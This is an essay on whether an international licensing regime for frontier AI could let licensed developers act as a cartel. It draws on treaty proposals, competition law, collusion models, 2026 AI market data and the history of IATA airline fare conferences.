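# Cartels and barriers to entry among internationally licensed AI developers

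## International AI licences and how they could produce a cartel

Under an international licensing regime for artificial intelligence, states would agree that only approved developers may build or release AI systems above a set level of capability or computing power. No such regime exists as of December 2026, but there are treaty drafts, academic designs and some national measures that resemble parts of one. Supporters want a regime because the most powerful systems might help people build cyber or biological weapons, or might escape human control, and because a state that regulates alone can be undercut by one with laxer rules.

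Licensing that keeps out dangerous AI developers also limits competition. The few firms with licences (the licensees) might come to act as a cartel, a group of competitors that agree to fix prices, limit output, divide markets or exclude rivals.

### What a licence would permit

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, found that most set a threshold of training compute and regulate the AI that exceeds it. Training compute is the total arithmetic used to make a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The campaign group ControlAI would require a training licence above 10^25 FLOP, while Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes 10^26 as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would have needed a licence under ControlAI's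 rule but fallen below the 10^26 threshold.

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes three stages that a licence could cover: hardware, training and deployment. In its example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. Licensing only deployment would be more like the rules for other risky activities, as *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) points out. But because thieves can steal a model before its release, there is also interest in licensing development, with conditions such as security against theft and a risk assessment before training starts.

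A developer without a licence could still work below the threshold. It could also build products on a licensee's model, but it would then pay whatever the licensee charges.

### Two designs, and who controls entry

In the more centralised design, an international body examines each developer and grants or refuses the licence. Detailed drafts of this design are hard to find, but some proposals include parts of it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes AI chips that would perform a very large training run only with a cryptographic licence, a digital permit that the chip can check. The developer would first have to pass an audit. The permit could expire after a set time, so the authority could revoke it by declining to renew it. It could also require signatures from all, or a majority, of a chosen group of governments. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, part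 of a draft treaty, would let an international agency monitor declared training runs, ask for copies of the model, and order a pause in one run or a whole class of them.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions and leave them to license firms. To be certified, a state would have to adopt common minimum standards in its own law and show that it can enforce them. Civil aviation works roughly this way, with the International Civil Aviation Organization writing standards and national authorities licensing pilots.

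Trager and colleagues sketch three kinds of national licence: one for developing and deploying each model above a compute threshold (10^24 FLOP is their example), one for firms that train such models, and one for large data centres, such as those with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Much of the enforcement comes through the data-centre licence, because its holder may not supply computing power to an unlicensed firm or project.

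States have their own reason to comply, because certified states would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones, and could also withhold advanced chips from them. In the stronger version of the plan, a state must write these restrictions into its law before it can get a certificate. Certified states then punish outsiders by default, and sparing them takes political effort. In Belfield's similar version, an international agency monitors national regimes, and only states with a certified regime may import state-of-the-art chips.

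The two designs give control over entry to different people. Direct licensing has a single approval process, so a start-up that is rejected has nowhere else to apply. If the permit needs every government's signature, any one government can veto a newcomer, perhaps to protect a developer of its own. Majority voting removes that veto but still lets a coalition block a newcomer. However, a single process can have one published rule, and a rejected applicant knows whose decision to challenge.

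If states are certified, a developer refused a licence in one certified country could apply in another, and a government that wants an AI industry has a reason to grant it. But a careful, capable firm in an uncertified country loses access to chips and export markets even if it has done nothing wrong. The common standards are also only minimums, so a state with a favoured national developer can impose further requirements on other developers.

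Some of the licence conditions would disadvantage newcomers even if every regulator were honest. The firm-level licence that Trager and colleagues describe depends partly on documented past compliance, and a new firm has little or no compliance record. This requirement is a barrier to entry in the strict sense, meaning a cost or rule that newcomers face and established firms do not. Smith, who favours licensing, concedes that overbroad rules could entrench a few powerful companies.

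Trager and colleagues would have their proposed organisation develop licensing standards with firms and national regulators. They also suggest reserving board seats for states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. There are practical reasons for both choices, since the firms have the expertise and powerful states may otherwise stay away. But the incumbents' home governments would get an outsized say over what an entrant must prove. Trager and colleagues themselves call industry capture of standards bodies "an ever-present concern".

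### How near practice has come

States have put neither design into effect. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) had to assume that the signatories would be the NATO members and China in order to discuss how an agreement might end. The closest existing arrangement is national and is not officially a licensing system.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order directs the security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. Under section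 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance requirement.

Later events cast doubt on the word "voluntary". On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable and Mythos, two models from the developer Anthropic. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the department told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from the models, and that the company withdrew both because it could not do so reliably. Mythos later became available again to a small group of approved cyber defenders. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that these steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step creates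 one, and that the regime lacks explicit authority from Congress.

*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reads the order differently, as evidence that the administration still has little interest in regulating the industry. That seems right from the order's text alone, but the government's conduct since then supports the critics, at least for the two developers affected, because both changed a release to suit the government. However, American developers were restrained without the protections of an ordinary licence, which has published criteria, a way to apply and usually a way to appeal a refusal.

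A private framework may be worse for a newcomer than open licensing. The administration completed its framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. Only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at a White House meeting that week, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement. Accounts differ on how much the big firms knew beforehand. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but sources told Semafor that those companies had not yet seen the details (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). The framework was still unpublished by mid-October, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered, among other things, according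 to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

Reddy explains how such a scheme can become more binding without any new law. The test is classified, so a developer can find out whether its model counts only by asking the government. Early access for trusted partners puts developers that stay out at a competitive disadvantage. Reddy also considers the possibility that developers will decline to take part and the framework will fall out of use, but finds this unlikely after what happened to Anthropic.

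Britain is seeking an international agreement on AI, but its plan contains no licence. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves good ends and is kept from bad actors. The independent checks could become a licence condition, though the announcement sets no consequence for failing one. Dedicated British legislation will wait for international agreement, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026)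 identifies American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from the technology companies as obstacles to that agreement.

### What competition law forbids

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, prohibits cartels and abuse of market power. Cartels have three main methods. Members fix prices when they agree on what to charge, such as a minimum price per million tokens (the word fragments developers use to bill for their models). They divide markets when they avoid competing for each other's customers, so that one licensee sells to European hospitals and another to Asian banks. They block entry when they jointly deny a rival something it needs, such as computing power or access to a shared safety test. An agreement to limit output works much like price fixing because scarcity raises prices, so the 2026 proposals for a coordinated AI slowdown raise a competition question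 even if the motive is safety.

The central rule in the United States is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Read literally, it would outlaw many ordinary contracts, since every contract restrains somebody. The Supreme Court therefore reads it as banning only unreasonable restraints, and judges have two ways of deciding which restraints are unreasonable.

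Courts condemn some conduct outright, or "per se". Once a prosecutor proves that competitors agreed to fix prices or divide up a market, the defendants cannot defend themselves by showing that the prices were fair or the purpose was good. Individuals can go to prison for such agreements. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the parties' market power, the agreement's harms and benefits to competition, and whether the parties could have achieved the benefits in a less restrictive way. A joint programme of safety testing would normally fall under the rule of reason. A joint refusal to deal with a newcomer could fall under either rule, depending partly on whether the group controls something the newcomer needs in order to compete.

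Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly prohibits agreements between companies, decisions by their associations and "concerted practices" (coordination that stops short of a formal agreement) whose object or effect is to restrict competition. If the object is anticompetitive, as with price fixing, the authorities need not prove the effect. Unlike the American text, Article 101 contains a written exception. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable, and the parties do not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. In principle, companies can claim the exception even for a price agreement, but they very rarely succeed.

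Both laws cover coordination between firms, which leaves a gap. If licensees keep prices high merely by watching and matching one another, which economists call tacit collusion, there may be no agreement to prosecute. And when a government refuses a newcomer's licence on its own initiative, the incumbents gain as much as if they had arranged the exclusion themselves, even though they have agreed on nothing.

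### Why licensing might help a cartel

An ordinary cartel has to decide who belongs, find a way to communicate, and deal with outsiders who undercut it. Licensing could help with all three. It limits competition at the frontier to licensed companies, and there would be few of them, as Belfield expected international governance to focus on 5 to 10 companies. It brings licensees together to write and revise the technical standards, because they know the most about them. It also punishes outsiders at public expense, since data centres must turn them away and states block their chips and exports. Licensees have a reason to defend the system because they earn extra profit, called licence rent, when others are kept out. Finke notes that some actor might spend resources to keep an agreement in force even after safe development had become possible.

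Some features of these designs would hinder a cartel, whose members need to know what their rivals are doing to catch anyone who cheats. Trager and colleagues would leave the monitoring of firms to national agencies, partly to keep technical secrets from spreading. The agency in the If Anyone Builds It treaty may not share information about declared training runs unless it finds a violation. These rules are meant to stop dangerous knowledge from leaking, but they could also keep one licensee from seeing another's plans.

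## Testing whether licensed developers could sustain a cartel

Every member of a cartel has a reason to break it. If five licensees agree on a high price, any one of them can take customers from the others by quietly undercutting them, and no court will enforce the agreement against it. The cartel therefore lasts only while each member expects to earn more by keeping the price up than by cheating. Economists have a standard condition for when that holds, which a drafter can apply to any proposed group of licensees, whether the collusion is tacit or explicit.

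### The condition

Suppose n licensees make the same product at the same cost, and customers buy from whoever is cheapest. At the agreed price the group makes a profit of π a year, so each member gets π/n. A member that charges slightly less takes the whole market and earns almost all of π for one year. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again.

How tempting this is depends on the discount factor, δ, which is what a dollar arriving next year is worth to the firm today. (At an interest rate of 11%, δ is about 0.90.) Keeping the agreement is worth π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …), which adds up to π/(n(1 − δ)). Cheating is worth π. Keeping the agreement pays at least as well when

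δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives this condition. Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.50 to sustain a cartel, three need 0.67 and five need 0.80. Adding members makes a cartel harder to sustain because each gets a smaller share of the agreed profit, and a member that cheats can take more customers from the others.

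If there is a chance h each year that an outsider or a leap in technology destroys the cartel for good, next year's profit arrives only with probability 1 − h. Each firm then weighs that profit by δ(1 − h) instead of δ, and the cartel can last only if δ(1 − h) is at least 1 − 1/n. The condition is the same if one of the members makes the leap and drives out the rest. The winner's prize may be huge, but it doesn't affect whether a member cheats, because each member has the same chance of winning it either way.

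A cartel of five licensees with δ = 0.90 fails if the yearly chance of disruption is 15%, because the effective discount factor is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, below the required 0.80. If licensing keeps out enough rivals to cut that chance to 5%, the factor rises to 0.855 and the cartel holds, even though the firms are no more patient. The break-even disruption risk is about 11% a year.

### What the example leaves out

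The example assumes that rivals take a year to respond to a firm that cheats, but AI developers can change a price in a day. If rivals take L years to notice and respond, the condition becomes (δ(1 − h))^L ≥ 1 − 1/n. If they respond after one month, the left side rises from 0.765 to 0.978 for the cartel that failed the test, and the cartel holds easily. It holds whenever rivals respond within ten months.

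| Equal licensees | Threshold | Highest yearly disruption risk the cartel survives, if replies take a year | Slowest reply it survives, if disruption risk is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 44% | 31 months |
| 3 | 0.67 | 26% | 18 months |
| 5 | 0.80 | 11% | 10 months |
| 9 | 0.89 | 1% | 5 months |

(All rows use δ = 0.90.)

An entrant also does a cartel little harm unless it can stay in the market. Ivaldi and colleagues consider a different case, in which an entrant forces prices down to cost for one period and then leaves. By their reasoning, a five-firm cartel survives if δ is at least 4/(5 − μ), where μ is the yearly chance of such entry. When μ is 15%, this threshold is about 0.825, so a cartel with δ = 0.90 survives, and it would continue to do so until μ passed 55%.

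Growth also helps the cartel, because it makes future profits larger relative to current ones. If demand grows at a rate g, the effective discount factor is multiplied by 1 + g, and growth of 5% a year would be enough to sustain the cartel that otherwise fails in the example. Growing markets usually attract entrants, which makes collusion harder, but Ivaldi and colleagues expect the direct effect of growth to outweigh this where barriers to entry are high, as they are under a licensing regime.

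The formula also omits factors that make collusion harder. Real firms have different costs and products, so they may never agree on a price. They also give secret discounts, and a firm that loses sales cannot always tell whether a rival undercut it or demand fell. Finally, the theory identifies what firms could sustain but does not predict what they will do. A group that passes the test may never form a cartel, though the possibility that it could is reason enough to want safeguards.

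### How real cartels have fared

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. Most sold intermediate goods and services, especially chemicals. They lasted 8.1 years on average (the median was 7) and had an average of 7.4 members. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a survey of earlier research, puts the average life nearer five years. Many of the cartels it covers collapsed within a year, and some lasted for decades. None of these samples is random. Very short cartels may escape notice, and nobody knows how cartels that were never caught compare.

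Almost 80% of the 81 cartels ended with antitrust intervention, and about a sixth had already broken up because of cheating or competition from outsiders. But the first figure overstates what the authorities achieved on their own, since members often report a cartel once it is no longer profitable. The French company Rhône-Poulenc, already under indictment over vitamins, gave evidence about its cartel in methionine, which Monsanto had refused to join and which had little effect on price. It did not disclose a second cartel, in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the entire world market.

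The 2006 survey finds that when cartels collapse without help from the authorities, entry and failed bargaining are more common causes than cheating. Entry can work quickly. Chinese producers' share of the world vitamin B6 market rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and by the first half of 1994 the cartel's members had decided to give up.

Levenstein and Suslow found that the number of members had no effect on how long a cartel lasted, which does not fit the formula well. They say that every comparable study has found the same. This may be because groups too large to collude never form a cartel and so never enter the sample. Fast replies would also explain the result, since they let even large groups pass the test. Either way, licensing eight developers instead of five is unlikely to give much protection against a cartel.

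The evidence on patience fits better. A cartel was more likely to collapse if one of its members earned too little to cover its interest payments, because such a firm cannot wait for its share of next year's profits. General interest rates made no difference in the international sample. However, *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) examined more than 500 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013 and found that more of them broke up when real interest rates were high.

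Whether a cartel lasted also depended on how it was organised. International cartels that actually carried out punishments were more likely to collapse, although in the formula the threat of a price war is what keeps members to the agreement. Cartels were less likely to collapse if they agreed in advance how to compensate a member that sold less than its quota, or if they relied on a trade association, although using an association also made them more likely to be caught. A licensing body that brings licensees together and collects their data could help a cartel in the same way as a trade association, and its meetings might arouse less suspicion because they would be lawful.

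The usual measure of the damage a cartel does is the overcharge, the percentage by which its price exceeds the competitive price. The economist John Connor's *Cartel overcharges* (2014) collects 2,041 estimates from more than 700 studies and court decisions. The median is 23%, so a customer who would have paid $100 pays $123. The mean is at least 49% because a minority of very large overcharges pulls it up, so the median is the better guide to a typical case. The median for international cartels was 1.38 times that for domestic ones. About 6% of cartel episodes had no effect on price. A 2024 edition of Connor's research covers 709 cartels and puts the median at 25%, according to Compass Lexecon's *On the plausibility of small cartel overcharges*.

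### The AI frontier in 2025 and 2026

To apply the test to AI, a drafter first has to count the firms. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. These were the best scores of the leading developers by mid-2026:

| Developer | Country | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | 161 |
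| Google | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | 155 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | 153 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 153 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 150 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.3 Beta | 149 |

The margins of error are several points wide, so the order in the lower half means little. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so even the last of the nine is less than a year behind the leader.

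In 2023 it was reasonable to expect fewer developers. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, because building one costs a great deal and serving each further customer costs little. The cost of staying at the frontier has since soared. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. But no monopoly has appeared, and the number of licensees would depend largely on the regime's licensing criteria. The threshold for sustaining a cartel would be 0.50 if only the top two developers qualified and 0.89 if all nine did.

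Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the most likely competitors outside a cartel. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put them three months behind the best closed models in October 2025, and Epoch found an average lag of four months from January 2026 onward. The lag is longer in cyber capabilities. Epoch estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026, and Britain's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Gaps this short would limit what a cartel could charge, because any customer content with slightly older capabilities could switch to an open-weight model.

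Whether licensing would remove these outsiders depends on the compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model about as capable as OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train. This is just under the 10^25 at which ControlAI would require a licence, and far below 10^26. DeepSeek would have needed a licence at the 10^24 that Trager and colleagues use as an example. A low threshold could therefore cut h sharply, while a high one would leave some of the cartel's strongest competitors in business if they could still get chips.

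The lead among frontier models changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. This turnover is not a suitable value for h in the formula, because a developer that loses the lead keeps selling, and sometimes one OpenAI model replaces another. A rival that leads for seven weeks is more like the entrant that comes and goes, which a cartel can survive.

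Rapid innovation does more harm to the bargaining. A licensee with a much better model will want a larger share of the market or a higher price, and two months later another licensee will want the same. The members would also have to decide whether releasing a better model at the old price counts as cheating, and falling costs would soon outdate any agreed price. If they fixed only prices and not quality, a firm could win customers with a better product.

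Differences in cost and size also make a cartel harder to sustain. Epoch AI reported in January 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, and a low-cost firm has less to fear from a price war. Small firms are also more tempted to cheat, because under Ivaldi and colleagues' condition for unequal shares, a firm with a share s of the market keeps to the agreement only if its discount factor is at least 1 − s. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. A firm with 2% of the market would need a discount factor of 0.98 if rivals took a year to respond, so the others would have to give it a bigger share to keep it in the agreement.

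A cartel member that undercuts the others also needs enough chips to serve the customers it wins. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. During a shortage, prices can be high without collusion, and undercutting brings in little extra business. Licensees could keep prices high for longer by agreeing to build fewer data centres, but there is little sign of restraint so far. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

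Developers publish what they charge per token, so rivals could respond to a public price cut within days, or faster if AI agents set the prices. But contracts with large companies and governments are private. A cartel member that wanted to cheat would therefore probably offer its discount there, and its rivals might not find out until the contract came up for renewal. In the table above, that delay could determine whether a cartel of five holds.

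Some developers also have a financial interest in their rivals. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek listed Google's parent company, Alphabet, among Anthropic's investors. A developer that takes a customer from a rival it partly owns loses some of the gain through its shareholding, which makes undercutting less attractive. A licensing authority could ask developers to disclose such shareholdings, or refuse to allow them.

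Large buyers can make collusion harder by combining their orders. The US government bought vaccines in bulk partly to give suppliers more reason to cheat on any cartel and fewer chances to retaliate against a cheater. Governments could buy AI in the same way. But Levenstein and Suslow found no significant effect of concentrated buyers on cartel survival, and large buyers sometimes prefer a private discount to opposing the cartel. In the Dutch market for road bitumen, the large builders joined the suppliers in a scheme that gave smaller builders a worse rebate.

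### How rivalry between states could break a cartel or divide it

Five of the nine developers in the table are American and four are Chinese. Their governments may care more about whose AI the world uses than about profits, and a state could encourage its licensee to undercut the agreed price abroad. If the state also covered the losses, the licensee would not fear a price war, so the threat of one would no longer hold the cartel together. Levenstein and Suslow excluded state-run cartels such as OPEC because those cartels also pursue national economic stability and political influence, so the averages from their sample are a poor guide here.

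Releasing a strong model's weights undercuts a cartel even more directly. In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. An American cartel would struggle to keep prices high against such a model unless its customers were forbidden to use it.

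Rivalry could instead split the market in two. About 80% of the cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's international sample divided territories or customers. National borders were convenient dividing lines because languages, currencies and distribution networks already separated the markets. If certified states refused AI from uncertified ones, as Trager and colleagues propose, the states themselves would keep the two markets separate.

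A cartel would then be easier to sustain within either bloc than in a single world market. Nine equal licensees in one world market need an effective discount factor of at least 0.89. If δ = 0.90 and they take a year to retaliate, they can sustain a cartel only if the risk of disruption is no more than about 1%. The limit rises to 11% for five licensees in an American bloc and 17% for four in a Chinese bloc. The risk itself would probably fall too, because the developers most likely to disrupt an American cartel are Chinese, and they would be shut out of the American bloc. Competition would survive mainly in countries that remained free to buy from both blocs.

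## Deciding whether licensees may set prices together: the airline fare conferences

For decades after 1946, international airlines openly fixed their fares through the International Air Transport Association (IATA), a trade association founded in 1945, and governments approved the results. The cartels that Levenstein and Suslow studied, by contrast, were illegal and had to operate in secret. Governments had respectable reasons for allowing the airlines to set fares together, and people will probably offer similar reasons for letting AI licensees do the same with their prices.

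### How the conferences worked

In 1944 states met in Chicago to settle the rules of post-war aviation, but they could not agree on which airlines could fly where or what they could charge. The United States and Britain then made their own agreement in Bermuda in February 1946. Toh's *Toward an International Open Skies Regime* (1998) explains that the United States had about 60% of the world's passenger traffic and that the British feared American domination. American airlines got the right to fly the agreed routes without advance limits on capacity or the number of flights. In return, the United States let IATA set the fares. Many other countries copied the agreement.

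The Foreign Office's *Final Act of the Civil Aviation Conference* (1946) made every fare between the two countries subject to both governments' approval. An airline had to file a new fare at least 30 days before charging it. The American regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board, had announced that it would approve IATA's conferences for one year, and its approval gave the airlines immunity from antitrust law. If a conference failed to agree, or if either government withheld approval, the two governments were to negotiate. If the negotiations failed, the government that objected to a fare could stop the other country's airline from flying at that fare.

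This last rule was supposed to be temporary. The American government promised to seek a law letting the Board set international fares itself, but 19 years later Congress was still holding hearings on a bill to regulate them (House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce, *International Air Fares*, 1965).

IATA had three regional conferences, which generally met every two years. A fare needed the unanimous consent of the participating airlines and then the approval of their governments. Unanimity gave the airlines with the highest costs a veto over cheaper fares. Shortly before the first jumbo jets entered service, Time reported on a conference of IATA's 104 members, which had some 2,000 proposals to consider. The American airlines had long wanted lower fares but had little chance of getting them, because airlines with higher costs insisted on keeping existing fares.

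An American airline could veto the old fares in turn, but a foreign government might then block its flights at the lower price. Most countries other than the United States in effect required airlines to comply with IATA fares in order to land, which helps explain how such a large cartel lasted. By the formula for equal firms, a cartel of 104 members would need an effective discount factor above 0.99. That exaggerates the difficulty, since far fewer airlines flew any one route, but IATA also had governments to turn away members that cut their fares, which an ordinary cartel does not.

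IATA also enforced the agreed fares. It fined airlines heavily for charging more or less, and by 1962 it had more than 20 enforcement officers, according to Travel Extra's *Remembering the 1962 IATA conference in Dublin*. Airlines usually hid their discounts by passing them through travel agents. In Southern Cross Review's *The Rise and Fall of the Airlines*, a compliance officer recalls questioning an agent whose customer had received 20% off. The agent earned only 7% commission, so the money must have come from the airline, but the agent's accounts showed a full fare. The officer's sworn evidence would not have stood up in court against those accounts, but IATA had its own judge, the Breaches Commissioner, who knew that airlines kept slush funds for discounts.

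Sir William Hildred, who ran IATA from 1946, had just helped negotiate the Bermuda agreement for Britain and had sat on its committee on rates. Time reported his claim that IATA had reduced international fares, and critics' reply that fares would have been lower still without it. Falling fares do not prove Hildred's claim, because better aircraft were also cutting costs. The American airlines tried to charge less and failed, which suggests that the critics were right, at least about the Atlantic.

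### Which of the governments' aims needed common fares

The best argument for the conferences concerned connecting tickets. Alves (2005), an official in the European Commission's competition department, gives the example of a passenger who flies from London to Prague via Paris on one ticket, using British Airways, Air France and the Czech airline CSA. The airline that issues the ticket collects the money and pays the others their shares. This practice, called interlining, requires airlines to accept one another's tickets, agree on how to divide the revenue and settle their debts. IATA set up a clearing house for those debts in January 1947, and 17 airlines settled $26 million through it in the first year.

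Airlines don't need to charge the same fare from London to Paris to sell tickets that combine their flights. Each could publish a price for its own part of the journey, and the airline selling the ticket could add the prices up. Common fares made the arithmetic easier before computers, but in 2006 the Department of Transportation tentatively found that airlines could arrange these interline fares without conferences (*DOT Proposes Revoking IATA's Antitrust Exemption*). By then IATA was preparing a substitute called Flex Fares, which took the average fully flexible fare on a route and added a premium for the right to change airlines, according to Business Travel News' *IATA Sets Interlined Fares*. IATA retired its standard industry fares in 2017, after concluding that technology had made its role in coordinating them redundant.

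Governments also feared a subsidy war, in which each state would pay its airline to undercut the others. A common fare prevents undercutting but not subsidies. Toh reports that Ireland's Aer Lingus flew the North Atlantic at a loss to bring in tourists, and that the Italian government once rescued Alitalia by converting its debt into shares. Governments could instead object only to particular fares that subsidies had made artificially low. Later agreements generally kept that power while letting airlines compete on price.

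Setting fares together does protect a weak national airline, because it stops efficient rivals from charging less. But passengers then pay more on every airline. A direct subsidy to the weak airline would cost them less, and taxpayers could see what they were paying. A state that wants to keep an expensive national AI developer in business can also subsidize it directly, so it should not need to raise the price of everyone else's AI.

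Time's *How the Great Sandwich War of 1958 Changed the Way We Eat* says that IATA also feared unbridled competition would endanger the safety and quality of flights. But the International Civil Aviation Organization, with help from IATA's airlines, had largely finished drafting its technical standards by 1949, separately from the fare conferences. This shows that competitors can write safety standards together without also agreeing on prices. Fares might still have affected safety, because airlines short of money might have been tempted to skimp on maintenance.

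### Sandwiches and empty seats

In April 1958 IATA's airlines introduced economy class on the North Atlantic, with common fares and seating. They could serve only coffee, tea, mineral water and simple, cold, inexpensive sandwiches. The Scandinavian airline SAS offered ox tongue, a lettuce heart, asparagus and carrots on a slice of bread. Pan American complained that its European competitors were serving full meals.

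IATA held a special meeting in London and ruled for Pan American. Time's *So Much for the Sandwich* reported that a sandwich had to include "a substantial and visible" chunk of bread, and that smoked salmon, oysters and caviar were banned. One airline's spokesman said it would keep serving the same food, even if it had to roll up the ham to let the bread show. IATA also fined SAS $20,000, though Time's later account attributes the fine to a sales letter that mocked its rivals' "rubbery indigestibles wrapped in cellophane".

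A price cartel had good reason to make this ruling. If a fare is well above the cost of carrying one more passenger, an airline gains by spending part of the difference on attracting that passenger. Its rivals do the same, and they all end up spending the extra profit from the high fare on things like lunches. To keep the profit, the cartel has to control the product as well as the price. Hettiarachchi (2018), in *The Quasi-Regulatory Regime of the International Air Transport Association*, finds that IATA used its fare coordination to make rules for service standards, travel agents and many other matters.

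Adding flights costs an airline far more than serving better food. In *Economic Regulation of Domestic Air Transport* (1974), the American economists George Douglas and James Miller studied routes within the United States, where a regulator, not a cartel, set fares and also kept new airlines out. They found that where fares were high, airlines competed by adding flights, so much of the extra revenue paid for empty seats.

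Suppose a flight with 100 seats costs $10,000 to run. At a fare of $125 it needs 80 passengers to cover its costs, but at $200 it needs only 50. If the regulator sets the fare at $200, a flight with 80 passengers makes a profit of $6,000, and each airline can try to win more of those passengers by offering more departures. They keep adding flights until the average plane carries about 50 people and no airline makes a profit. Passengers get more departure times and more empty seats beside them, but many would rather save $75 on the fare.

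IATA's members had a similar problem. In the 1970s IATA's director general, Knut Hammarskjöld, said that the North Atlantic suffered from "massive overcapacity", according to *N. Atlantic "A Shambles"*, a note in Lloyd's Maritime and Commercial Law Quarterly. He also complained of rising costs and a slump in traffic, so fixed fares were probably only part of the cause.

Many governments outside the United States dealt with the waste by limiting competition further. They fixed capacity in advance, tried to split the traffic evenly between the two countries' airlines, and often had the airlines share their revenue. An airline that shares its revenue equally with its rival has much less reason to add a flight or improve its food.

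AI licensees that fixed a price per token could still compete by offering faster answers, higher usage limits or better models (which might encourage racing). Customers would get something for the high price, though not necessarily what they would have chosen. Licensees that wanted to keep the profit would have to limit this competition too, so a regulator who permits a common price should expect them to ask later for control over quality and capacity.

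### How the fares broke down before the immunity ended

Charter companies, which did not belong to IATA, competed for holiday travellers. In 1977 Freddie Laker's airline began a cheap service across the Atlantic that took many tourists from the scheduled airlines. Non-member airlines from developing countries, especially in Southeast Asia, were offering discounts of up to 50%. IATA members responded by secretly cutting fares through extra commissions to travel agents. Later, Singapore Airlines, Thai International and Cathay Pacific, all outside IATA, forced members such as Japan Airlines to match their fares openly.

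Joint pricing would be more dangerous among AI licensees than among airlines whose customers could choose a carrier outside the fare conference, because licensing would keep some outside competitors from entering the market.

In 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board ordered IATA to show cause why the Board should not withdraw its approval of the fare agreements. IATA accused the United States of forcing its antitrust law on the rest of the world. But in October 1979 IATA reorganised, separating its technical, legal and financial work from the coordination of fares.

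The United States also negotiated new agreements that made it harder to block a low fare. Under the Bermuda system, either government could hold up a fare by objecting to it. A 1978 agreement with Israel let a fare stand unless both governments rejected it. An agreement with the Netherlands gave each government control only over fares for journeys that began in its own territory.

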